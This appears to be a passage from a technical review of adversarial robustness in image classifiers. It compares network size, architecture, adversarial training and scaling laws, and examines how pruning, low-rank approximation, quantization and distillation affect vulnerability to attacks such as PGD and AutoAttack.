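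Most of the gap therefore lies between the five-layer network and the whole ResNet family, which differ in more than size. The five-layer network has no residual blocks, and its filters cover 7 by 7 pixels. It starts with 32 filters and doubles that number at each layer, for a total of about 8.5 million weights. A ResNet with 8 or 20 layers can have far fewer weights. The experiment is better evidence for shallow networks than for networks with few parameters, and it cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the other design choices.

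The attacks were also limited. Rodriguez and colleagues aimed each one at the class that the network considered least likely. This makes no difference with two classes, but with four it is harder than causing any error, so the OCT figures may be too high. They did not run an adaptive attack, a black-box attack or AutoAttack, any of which might have found errors that PGD missed. FGSM never did better than PGD, so one warning sign of gradient masking is absent.

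The team offered two explanations for the result. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, were concentrated on the diseased area for the five-layer network and scattered for ResNet-50. In a two-dimensional projection of each network's internal features, images also lay closer to the boundary between classes for ResNet-50 than for the five-layer network, though the team acknowledges that such projections discard a lot of information. After adversarial training, however, ResNet-50 had more concentrated saliency maps than ResNet-8 but was less robust on two of the three datasets, which counts against the saliency explanation.

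Other evidence on medical images is less favourable to small networks. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) found that architecture made little difference against universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many images. Rodriguez and colleagues cite this study but object that it compared only large networks.

### The same networks with adversarial training

In the second half of the study, the team adversarially trained the four ResNets and attacked them with PGD at larger budgets. The results, again in percent, were:

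| Images | Training budget | Test budget | Attack | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3 | 10 | None | 94.01 | 88.27 | 84.92 | 89.90 |
| | | | PGD | 82.14 | 74.05 | 72.96 | 61.11 |
| Dermoscopy | 1 | 1 | None | 88.14 | 89.56 | 88.02 | 89.64 |
| | | | PGD | 82.37 | 74.49 | 80.01 | 74.92 |
| OCT | 10 | 4 | None | 78.12 | 71.01 | 62.77 | 88.67 |
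| | | | PGD | 47.28 | 62.56 | 57.06 | 67.95 |

At these test budgets, the adversarially trained networks beat the ordinarily trained ones by more than 60 points on X-rays, 73 on dermoscopy and 46 on OCT. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 therefore classified at most about 1% of X-rays correctly at a budget of 10.

Adversarial training also protected against much larger changes to the images than using a small network did. On X-rays, the undefended five-layer network kept 88.37% accuracy at a budget of 1, while the adversarially trained ResNet-8 kept 82.14% at a budget of 10. On dermoscopy images, the five-layer network kept 92.63% at a budget of 0.1, and the ResNet-8 kept 82.37% at a budget of 1.

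Accuracy on clean images fell as a result. ResNet-50 dropped from 96.90% to 89.90% on X-rays, and three of the four networks ended below 80% on OCT. A better training procedure may avoid much of this loss. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* used large X-ray datasets and gave real and attacked images separate batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values according to their average and spread. It found no significant difference in diagnostic performance, measured as the area under the ROC curve, between this model and an ordinarily trained one.

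No single size was best after adversarial training. ResNet-8 was the most robust on X-rays and dermoscopy, and ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training will probably be the most robust, or the smallest network if clean accuracies are similar. Their rule identifies the most robust network in all three cases but is a poor guide to how the others rank. On X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under attack, and the same was true of ResNet-8 on OCT.

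Another possible explanation is the training budget. The smallest ResNet did best on X-rays and dermoscopy, where the team used budgets of 3 and 1, and the largest did best on OCT, where the budget was 10. This fits the theoretical result that a network needs more parameters to protect a wider region around each example. But three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and OCT also had more classes and far more images.

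The training attacks were fairly weak. On dermoscopy and OCT, they took five steps, each a tenth of the budget, so they could move a pixel at most half the budget from its starting point. Mądry and colleagues' training attack took seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8, so it could move a pixel by up to 14, or 1.75 times the budget. A stronger training attack might have changed the ranking.

### Why parameter counts are a poor measure

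Counting parameters would be a convenient way to compare models, but Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, argue that the count reveals little about how complex a trained model is. They propose a measure called effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each λᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves along one direction in parameter space, and z is a positive constant. A direction with λ much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and a flat direction adds almost nothing, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data have determined.

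Suppose z = 1. A network with a million parameters has an effective dimensionality of 49.5 if 50 directions have λ = 99 and the rest are flat. A network with 100,000 parameters and 200 such directions has an effective dimensionality of 198. By this measure, the second network is four times as complex, although it has a tenth as many parameters.

The study tested families of common image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Models with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. In most families, larger models had lower effective dimensionality and tended to be slightly more robust than smaller ones. Across families, size had little correlation with robustness, so an engineer who switches to a smaller model from a different family can't predict the effect on robustness from the parameter counts.

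Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. One variant, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, lowered it by an average of 19% to 24%, depending on the network, and by 29% to 31% when combined with extra data. After removing outliers, Khachaturov and Mullins estimated that a fall of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points in accuracy under attack relative to clean accuracy.

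Dividing by clean accuracy has the same drawback as an attack success rate, since an inaccurate model can score well. For AutoAttack, Khachaturov and Mullins also leniently counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the model's top five. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR sets did not follow the main trend. The measure also concerns changes to a model's parameters, whereas an attacker changes its inputs, and Khachaturov and Mullins do not claim that one causes the other.

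### Early evidence for wider networks

The belief that robust networks must be large owes much to the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights because each layer's weights connect every input channel to every output channel. They trained both in three ways and attacked them with a budget of 8. The accuracies, in percent, were:

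| Training | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM attacks | Narrow | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD attacks | Narrow | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under PGD attack. Here, width mainly helped the network keep more of its clean accuracy while learning to resist attack, and a far narrower network was almost as robust.

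The wide network also fitted its training data much more closely, with a loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images compared with 1.11 for the narrow one. But it had largely memorized how to withstand attacks on those images, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. It was probably limited mainly by a shortage of training data rather than of capacity.

Very small networks failed in a different way. The experiments on handwritten digits began with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a further layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training produced accurate classifiers even at small sizes, but PGD training with a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, led the small networks to predict the same digit for every image, which made them stable but useless as classifiers.

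Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may easily separate two groups of points, but an l∞ budget turns each point into a square, and the line may cut through some of the squares. The boundary then has to bend to avoid them, and a very small network may be unable to represent such a boundary.

### Where to remove layers

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later examined which parts of a network need the capacity. The study started from WideResNet-34-10, a wide residual network that defense researchers often use. It has three stages of five residual blocks each. Later stages process a coarser version of the image but use more filters, so the last stage contains most of the parameters.

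One study varied the number of blocks in each of a network's three stages between 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million, the arrangement of the blocks alone changed accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 6 points. The most robust network had 9 blocks in the first stage, 7 in the second and 1 in the third. It had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

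The five most robust networks all had a last stage of 1 or 3 blocks. In tests that changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last raised it. Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it and saved more parameters. A network with the last stage cut to 40% of its usual width had 17 million parameters and kept about 55% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with about 52% for the standard design.

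Such cuts have a limit. Removing the last stage completely lowered robustness by 2 points compared with the standard network. Keeping one block in that stage, at a fifth of the usual width, gave about the same robustness as the standard network with 70% fewer parameters.

Huang and colleagues then scaled their narrowed design up and down:

| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
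|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The largest network has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 4.45 points more robust accuracy, and most of that gain comes from the first fourfold increase. The network with 4.27 million parameters is less than a tenth of the size of the standard WideResNet-34-10, yet more robust. These results support using a small model on a device with little memory better than the medical study does, because all of these networks were adversarially trained and attacked with the full budget of 8.

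To explain the result, the team derived an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights:

Lipschitz constant ≤ the product over all layers of (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

Here hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the typical size of its weights. If every layer has 100 units and σ = 0.05, each layer contributes a factor of (10 + 10) × 0.05 = 1, and ten layers give a bound of 1. With 400 units per layer and the same σ, each factor is 2 and the bound is 1,024. Added width and depth can therefore make a network much more sensitive, but only if the weights stay the same size. Halving σ in the wider network would bring the bound back to 1. The bound assumes independent, normally distributed weights, which training does not produce.

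Measurements on the trained networks supported part of this explanation. Narrowing the last stage lowered the whole network's sensitivity, whereas narrowing the first lowered it only locally. Narrowing the second stage also lowered overall sensitivity but did not improve robustness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. The smallest network in the table was the least sensitive and changed its predictions least often under attack, but this did not make up for its accuracy on unaltered images, which was the lowest in the table.

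The new design improved accuracy under AutoAttack modestly. With standard adversarial training, a redesigned network of 68 million parameters reached 50.03%, compared with 49.18% for a conventional one of 66 million. Cutting VGG-11, a simpler kind of network, from 9.23 to 5.83 million parameters raised its accuracy from 39.84% to 40.65%. Training choices made a larger difference. The conventional network's accuracy peaked at 49.18% and fell to 46.06% by the end of training, so stopping at the right time added over 3 points. A training method that used 500,000 additional images raised the same network's accuracy to 60.96%.

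### Depth, width and the design of blocks

Two larger studies broadly confirmed that the arrangement of layers matters as much as their number. For one of them, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks. Deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation per image. Rescaling standard wide networks by this rule improved robust accuracy by about 2 points with roughly half the parameters. Redesigning the residual block also raised accuracy under PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%, while the network stayed at about 270 million parameters.

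*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained over 150 models on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, and kept the parameter count near the 26 million of a standard ResNet-50 when comparing designs. ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Changing these to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.35%, and accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4 from 30.43% to 33.33%. A short last stage therefore helped on a second dataset and in a different kind of ResNet.

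Their smallest finished model was more robust than a wide ResNet with 2.6 times as many parameters, and it beat ResNet-50 by 9.18 points under AutoAttack. A well-designed small network can therefore be more robust than a poorly designed large one, but among adversarially trained models of the same design, larger ones were more robust.

Filter size had an even larger effect than the new arrangement of blocks. Replacing the usual filters with 7-by-7-pixel filters raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the same attack to 34.67%. The five-layer medical network also had 7-by-7 filters, which may explain some of the advantage that Rodriguez and colleagues attributed to its low complexity. This is a guess, because Peng and colleagues tested the filters only with adversarial training.

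Design rules do not always carry over between datasets or combine well. Squeeze-and-excitation, a component that strengthens or weakens whole channels of a network, lowered robustness in the 2022 study until the team modified it, but Peng and colleagues found that the ordinary version helped on ImageNet. They also found three changes to layer widths that each improved robustness, but combining all three worked less well than using the best one alone.

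### How much does extra size buy?

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how performance changes with model size, data and computation. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. In their scaling law, the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to training computation raised to the power 0.01.

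With that exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model at 60% would reach 61.4%, or 62.8% with a hundred times the computation. Carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so ten times the computation produced about nine times the emissions. The team fitted the accuracy formula over a range of only two orders of magnitude, so predictions far beyond that are uncertain.

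The benefit of a larger model also depended on the amount of training data. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained only on the original images, the choice of loss function and whether they averaged weights during training had a large effect. Once they added a million synthetic images, those choices mattered less and model size mattered more. This is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose wide network had enough capacity to fit its training set but did poorly on new images.

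Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured size and data separately. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other symbols are constants that the team estimated. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term. If the second term is much larger, engineers would reduce the loss more by using the extra computation to train on more images.

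The team found this imbalance in the leading model of the time, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters that scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Using the same amount of training computation, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more data and reached 71.59%, with 93.11% clean accuracy. They also estimated that a model half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, provided it trains on more data. A developer who needs a small model for a fast or cheap device can often have one without losing robustness, though it takes longer to train.

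Bartoldson and colleagues still set the record with a very large model, WideResNet-94-16, using more computation. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the best RobustBench entry in mid-2024. The network is deeper than their 316-million-parameter model of the same width, and they trained it on 500 million images. It scored about 2 points higher than the 79-million-parameter network.

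Their formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90% whatever the model's size. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Some of the remaining error comes from test images that no longer clearly show the labelled object after the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and the team judged that 727 had this problem. Without those images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%. The check was small, and the reviewers were not independent.

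### Why the medical and photographic results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in attack budget. The undefended five-layer network did well against changes of 0.1 to 2 grey levels, while the capacity experiments on photographs used a budget of 8. At 8, Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks had almost no robustness at either width. A small network may therefore have an advantage over a narrow range of budgets, where the attack is strong enough to defeat the large networks but too weak to defeat the small one.

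The tasks also differ in difficulty. Five layers were enough to classify the medical images with over 96% accuracy, so the deeper ResNets had more capacity than the task required. Ordinary training does not force a network to use spare capacity for stability, and the network may learn faint patterns that help slightly on clean images but are easy for an attacker to alter. Adversarial training penalizes those patterns and makes the task harder, so the extra capacity becomes useful. The law of robustness is consistent with both outcomes, since it implies that a large network can be smooth, not that it will be.

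Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical teams without the expertise or resources for adversarial training choose the smallest network that performs adequately. This is sensible, because a smaller network needs less computing power and their evidence suggests it may resist very small changes. But it is a poor reason to skip adversarial training for teams that are able to do it, and the study did not test larger edits such as the added and removed tumours in the mammogram experiment. The team also left the five-layer network, the best of the undefended networks, out of its adversarial training, so it is unknown whether that network would have kept its lead once every network had the same defense.

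## Pruned, low-rank, quantized and distilled models

Many developers compress a large trained network to fit a phone, a medical device or a car's computer. The four common methods are pruning, low-rank approximation, quantization and distillation. None of them is a dependable defense against adversarial inputs. Compression that preserves clean accuracy often leaves a network about as easy to attack as before, and some kinds make it easier to attack.

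### How the four methods work

Pruning removes weights. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the full network.
2. Choose a sparsity, the share of weights to remove. At 90% sparsity, a network with 10 million weights keeps 1 million.
3. Rank the weights by importance, usually by their absolute size, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero.
4. Train the remaining weights a little longer, a step called fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy.

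Unstructured pruning removes individual weights that are small. It sets them to zero but leaves the layers the same shape, so the network runs only slightly faster on ordinary chips. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels. This makes the layers smaller and speeds up the network on ordinary hardware, but it usually loses more accuracy at the same sparsity, because removing a whole filter also removes some useful weights. Engineers can remove the same share from every layer, or set one target for the whole network and let the share vary by layer.

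Low-rank approximation replaces a layer's weight matrix with the product of two smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while a 1,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-1,000 matrix have 100,000 between them. The smaller layer responds to only 50 independent directions in its input. Engineers choose these directions using the singular value decomposition, which breaks the original matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the layer stretches an input along the pair's input direction. Engineers keep the 50 pairs with the largest singular values.

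Quantization often reduces a network's numbers from 32 bits to 8, which allows 256 values. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, with 127 steps on each side of zero, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38/127, or about 0.2992. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during further training so the weights can adapt to it.

Distillation trains a second network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, which contain more information than the correct labels alone. If the first network gives an image a 70% probability of being a 7 and a 30% probability of being a 1, the second network can learn that the two digits look alike.

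### Why compressible layers are easier to attack

Structured pruning and low-rank approximation work best when a few neurons or directions account for most of a layer's output, because the others can be removed with little effect. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the same property helps attackers, because the few strong directions amplify whatever lies along them, including an attacker's change to the input.

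Take a layer with two singular values, 5 and 5, and another with 7 and 1. They have the same overall strength, since 5² + 5² and 7² + 1² both equal 50. Suppose a clean input has length 1 and lies halfway between the two directions. Both layers turn it into an output of length 5. An attacker then adds a change of length 0.1:

- The first layer stretches the change to 0.5 whatever its direction, which is 10% of the clean output.
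- The second layer stretches it to 0.7 if it lies along the strong direction, which is 14% of the clean output. Along the weak direction, the change stays at 0.1.

Random noise changes the output of both layers by the same average amount (measured by squared length), so a test with noise would not reveal the difference. The difference can be much larger with more directions. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 does not amplify anything, while a layer with the same overall strength in a single direction amplifies changes along it tenfold.

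Barsbey and colleagues express this as a limit on how much a layer can stretch any input. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs and weight matrix W, the limit is

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − r) / (1 − s)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, and ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the layer's overall strength. k is the number of dominant singular values, and r is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside those k. The spread s is the gap between the largest and smallest dominant values, as a fraction of the largest. For a given overall strength, the limit rises as fewer singular values dominate and as the largest exceeds the others by more.

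In the example, the first layer has k = 2 and r = s = 0, so its limit is exactly 5. The second has k = 1, r = 1/8 and s = 0, so its limit is 8.75, above the true value of 7.

A similar bound applies when a layer's strength is concentrated in a few neurons, the property that structured pruning exploits. Under an l∞ budget, the bound depends on the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron, the same sum that determined the shift in the linear model. When a few neurons hold most of a layer's strength, their sums are large.

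Across a network, the layers' factors multiply, but an amplified change grows further only if it leaves one layer along a direction that the next also amplifies. The full bound corrects for this alignment. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers, the bound was about ten times too high, but it correlated strongly (0.947) with the measured rise in loss under attack as the rank of the layers varied.

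### Experiments on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on handwritten digits. They added a penalty that concentrated the layer's strength in fewer singular directions while holding its overall strength fixed. As they increased the penalty, the network tolerated heavier low-rank compression, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

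They also checked whether attacks use the strong directions. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, they compared attacks on 100 images with the layer's 20 leading directions. Attacks on the ordinary network used all 20, while those on the compressible network concentrated on a few. In one example, PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps. A black-box attack that used only the network's scores took about 200 steps to find the vulnerable directions.

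The effect also appeared in two pretrained image transformers, Swin and ViT. The team fine-tuned Swin on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and ViT on CIFAR-10, with a penalty that concentrated strength in fewer neurons. They then attacked the models with an improved form of PGD and a budget of 2 grey levels. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Penalty | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
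|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9 | 38.4 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| 0.001 | 87.7 | 36.0 | 92.6 | 36.2 |
| 0.01 | 88.0 | 32.6 | 89.3 | 21.9 |
| 0.05 | 88.1 | 15.5 | 87.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 | 82.9 | 11.1 |

With the strongest penalty, Swin lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 30.1 points of accuracy under attack. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have concluded that the penalty did little harm.

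Adversarial training with the full budget of 8 made all the networks more robust, but the more compressible ones remained weaker by a similar relative amount. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Networks were trained on CIFAR-100, and then only their last layer was retrained for CIFAR-10. Those that were more compressible after the first stage were less robust on the second task. A company that builds on someone else's compressible model may therefore inherit its weakness.

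Networks with more concentrated weights were more vulnerable both to attacks tailored to each image and to universal perturbations, while larger weights overall were linked to greater vulnerability only to the tailored attacks.

Most of these tests used networks that were compressible but not yet compressed. In a further test, the team adversarially trained two versions of ResNet-18, an ordinary one and a compressible one trained with the penalty, and then removed filters from both. At every level of pruning, the compressible network was less accurate than the unpruned ordinary network, both with and without an attack. At high levels, however, the ordinary network lost much more accuracy than the compressible one, so the penalty may be worthwhile for developers who have to prune heavily. Fine-tuning after pruning did not fully solve the problem. Even when it included attacked images, robustness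 fell much faster than clean accuracy as more filters were removed.

Pruning each layer according to how concentrated its strength was helped a pruned network keep more of its accuracy, as did evening out the strongest filters during training. Barsbey and colleagues also suggest combining moderate pruning or low-rank approximation with quantization or distillation, but they did not test those combinations, and their theory does not cover quantization.

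### Why some studies found that sparsity helps

Some studies have found that compression can help. Barsbey and colleagues cite papers from 2018 to 2022 by Guo, Balda, Liao and their respective colleagues that found sparsity beneficial. They also cite a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity improved robustness but excessive sparsity reduced it.

Part of the disagreement arises because penalties that encourage sparsity usually also shrink the weights, which lowers a network's sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues applied an ordinary sparsity penalty to ResNet-18 without correcting for the smaller weights. Robustness rose slightly when the penalty was very weak, but with stronger penalties the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit of smaller weights.

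The type of sparsity also matters. Sparsity within a neuron can help against small changes to every input, while concentration in a few neurons does harm. For example, a neuron with 100 weights of 0.1 and a neuron with four weights of 0.5 both have an l2 norm of 1, but the sum of absolute weights, which an l∞ attacker can exploit, is 10 for the first and only 2 for the second. In the experiments, a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero offset the harm from concentrated neurons under l∞ attacks, but it gave no such benefit when singular values were concentrated and the attacker had an l2 budget.

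Some favourable results also rest on weak attacks. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) criticize a study that found structured pruning could improve robustness without adversarial training. The study tested its networks only with FGSM.

### Pruning methods designed for robustness

Adversarial pruning methods are designed to keep a network's loss low under attack, rather than on clean inputs as in ordinary pruning. Many give each weight an importance score, adjust the scores during training on attacked images, and then remove the weights with the lowest scores. Piras and colleagues identified 26 such methods and tested 11 with available code. They produced 168 pruned networks, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked them with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8.

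The table below shows four methods that prune an already trained network. All use unstructured pruning on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
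| RADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |

Pruning reduced robust accuracy in every case, even where clean accuracy rose, but keeping a well-chosen 1% of the weights preserved most of the robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, HARP lost about 4 points of robust accuracy and gained nearly 2 points of clean accuracy. FlyingBird, which prunes during training, reached 42.02% under AutoAttack at the same sparsity. These were the only two methods above 40% at that sparsity on CIFAR-10, and both choose a separate sparsity for each layer. Their success is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that removing parameters from a network's last stage is safer than removing them from earlier stages.

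PwoA loses much more robustness at high sparsity than the other three methods in the table. After pruning, it trains the network to imitate the robust original, whereas the others use adversarial training. Imitation may be too weak a substitute when few weights remain, although PwoA also differs from the others in other ways.

Pruning sometimes raised robust accuracy. HYDRA raised VGG-16's from 42.78% to 43.81% on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, and HARP raised ResNet-18's from 42.08% to 45.95% on SVHN at 95% sparsity. The SVHN results are less reliable because several methods needed new code for that dataset and some failed to train.

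Structured pruning generally gave worse results than unstructured pruning. With 90% structured sparsity, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 41.59% accuracy under AutoAttack when pruned with HARP and 37.30% with RADMM. The exception was TwinRep, whose structured version reached 44.30%, slightly better than its unstructured version.

Piras and colleagues tested simply removing the smallest weights, because most of the papers that proposed these methods had not compared them with it. Removing the same share from each layer gave only 30.04% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. LAMP, a rule that takes little compute and sets a different share for each layer, raised this to 36.98%, which was higher than five of the ten specialized unstructured methods on the same network.

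The benchmark also showed that the choice of attack had inflated earlier results. For the methods that Piras and colleagues could compare, the original papers' PGD figures were about 2 to 6 points higher than the AutoAttack figures, although the sparsities did not always match exactly. The ranking of the methods also changed with the attacker's budget. HARP did best against small changes, FlyingBird around the standard budget of 8, and HYDRA against larger changes.

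### Pruned and quantized brain-signal decoders

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested whether mild compression alone changes the risk of attack on networks that read electrical brain signals and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. In medical devices, such decoders can let people control equipment without moving. The data came from nine people, with separate recording sessions for training and testing, and the study repeated each experiment with three random starting points.

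Rehman and Shafique compressed two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet. They used unstructured pruning of 30%, 50% and 70%, followed by fine-tuning, and two forms of 8-bit quantization. The white-box attack was PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. It used an l∞ budget of 0.005 in the units of the rescaled signal. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
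| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 |
| | 30% pruned | 57.47 | 23.06 |
| | 50% pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| | 70% pruned | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| | 8-bit, after training | 57.42 | 22.57 |
| | 8-bit, quantization-aware | 57.45 | 22.52 |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73 | 42.39 |
| | 50% pruned | 57.47 | 42.12 |
| | 8-bit, after training | 57.60 | 42.08 |

Apart from the 70% pruned network, every EEGNet version had a clean accuracy between 57% and 58.4% and an accuracy under attack between 22% and 24%, so compression made little difference to either.

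The 70% pruned network had the highest accuracy under attack of all the EEGNet versions, but its clean accuracy was close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. The attack removed only 8% of the pruned network's clean accuracy, compared with 60% for the full-precision network, because the pruned network already got few answers right without an attack.

Pruning made attacks transfer slightly less well. Rehman and Shafique measured transfer efficiency, the accuracy lost to a transfer attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct one, so a value of 1 means that both do equal damage. For EEGNet, the efficiency was 0.963 for attacks computed on the full-precision network and used against the 50% pruned version, and 0.928 for attacks from the pruned version against the full-precision network. For ShallowConvNet, the figures were 0.897 and 0.904. The reduction appeared in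 all nine people, but its practical value is small. At an efficiency of 0.928, the full-precision EEGNet kept about 25% accuracy under the transfer attack, compared with about 23% under the direct one.

Attacks transferred almost perfectly between the full-precision and 8-bit versions of EEGNet, with efficiencies of at least 0.994, so an attacker who has the original network doesn't need the 8-bit version running on the device. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction before and after quantization, but less so after 50% pruning. Rehman and Shafique think this probably explains the difference in transfer between the two methods, but they don't consider it proven because the relationship was not consistently significant from one person to another.

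The study also tested the quantized networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small commercial computer. Predictions on the device matched the simulated ones in 95% to 98% of cases, so the conclusions about attacks probably apply to real hardware. Eight-bit ShallowConvNet had 26% lower latency and used 21% less power than the original, but 8-bit EEGNet took more than twice as long as its original, probably because part of it still ran at full precision and the device had to convert between formats. The study covers only one dataset and digital attacks, and it did not test structured pruning.

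Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025), in *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, had less encouraging results with adversarial training. They compressed models for very small devices using quantization, pruning and clustering, which makes groups of weights share a value. This generally reduced robustness, but combining techniques was no worse than using one alone, and some of the techniques improved resistance to small changes to the input.

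### How rounding can mask gradients

Gradient masking is a particular risk with quantized networks. Suppose a network rounds an internal value to the nearest 0.1. A value of 0.47 becomes 0.5, as do 0.469 and 0.471, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the product of the slopes of all the steps in between, so one zero slope makes the gradient zero. The network is still vulnerable, because an attacker who moves the value to 0.449 changes the rounded value to 0.4, which may change the answer.

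This problem arises when the network rounds the values it computes between input and output. Rounding only the stored weights does not cause it, because the output can still change smoothly with the input. Using fewer bits makes the steps between rounded values wider, so an attacker who tries small random changes to the input is also less likely to cross one.

A tester can apply the workaround of Athalye and colleagues by treating each rounding step as if its slope were 1 when computing the gradient. The tester can also build an attack on a full-precision copy and try it on the quantized network. If that works much better than the direct attack, the quantized network is probably masking its gradients.

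Rehman and Shafique compared direct attacks on an 8-bit EEGNet with attacks transferred from the full-precision version. The direct attacks reduced accuracy to 22.57% and the transferred attacks reduced it to 22.78%. Since the direct attacks were as effective as the transferred ones, there was no sign of gradient masking. However, their networks used 8 bits, and lower precision is a harder case.

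Reports that very low precision improves adversarial robustness are hard to interpret unless the attacks accounted for rounding. For example, *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier ImageNet study in which networks with fewer bits resisted adversarial attacks better but coped less well with natural corruptions.

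### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

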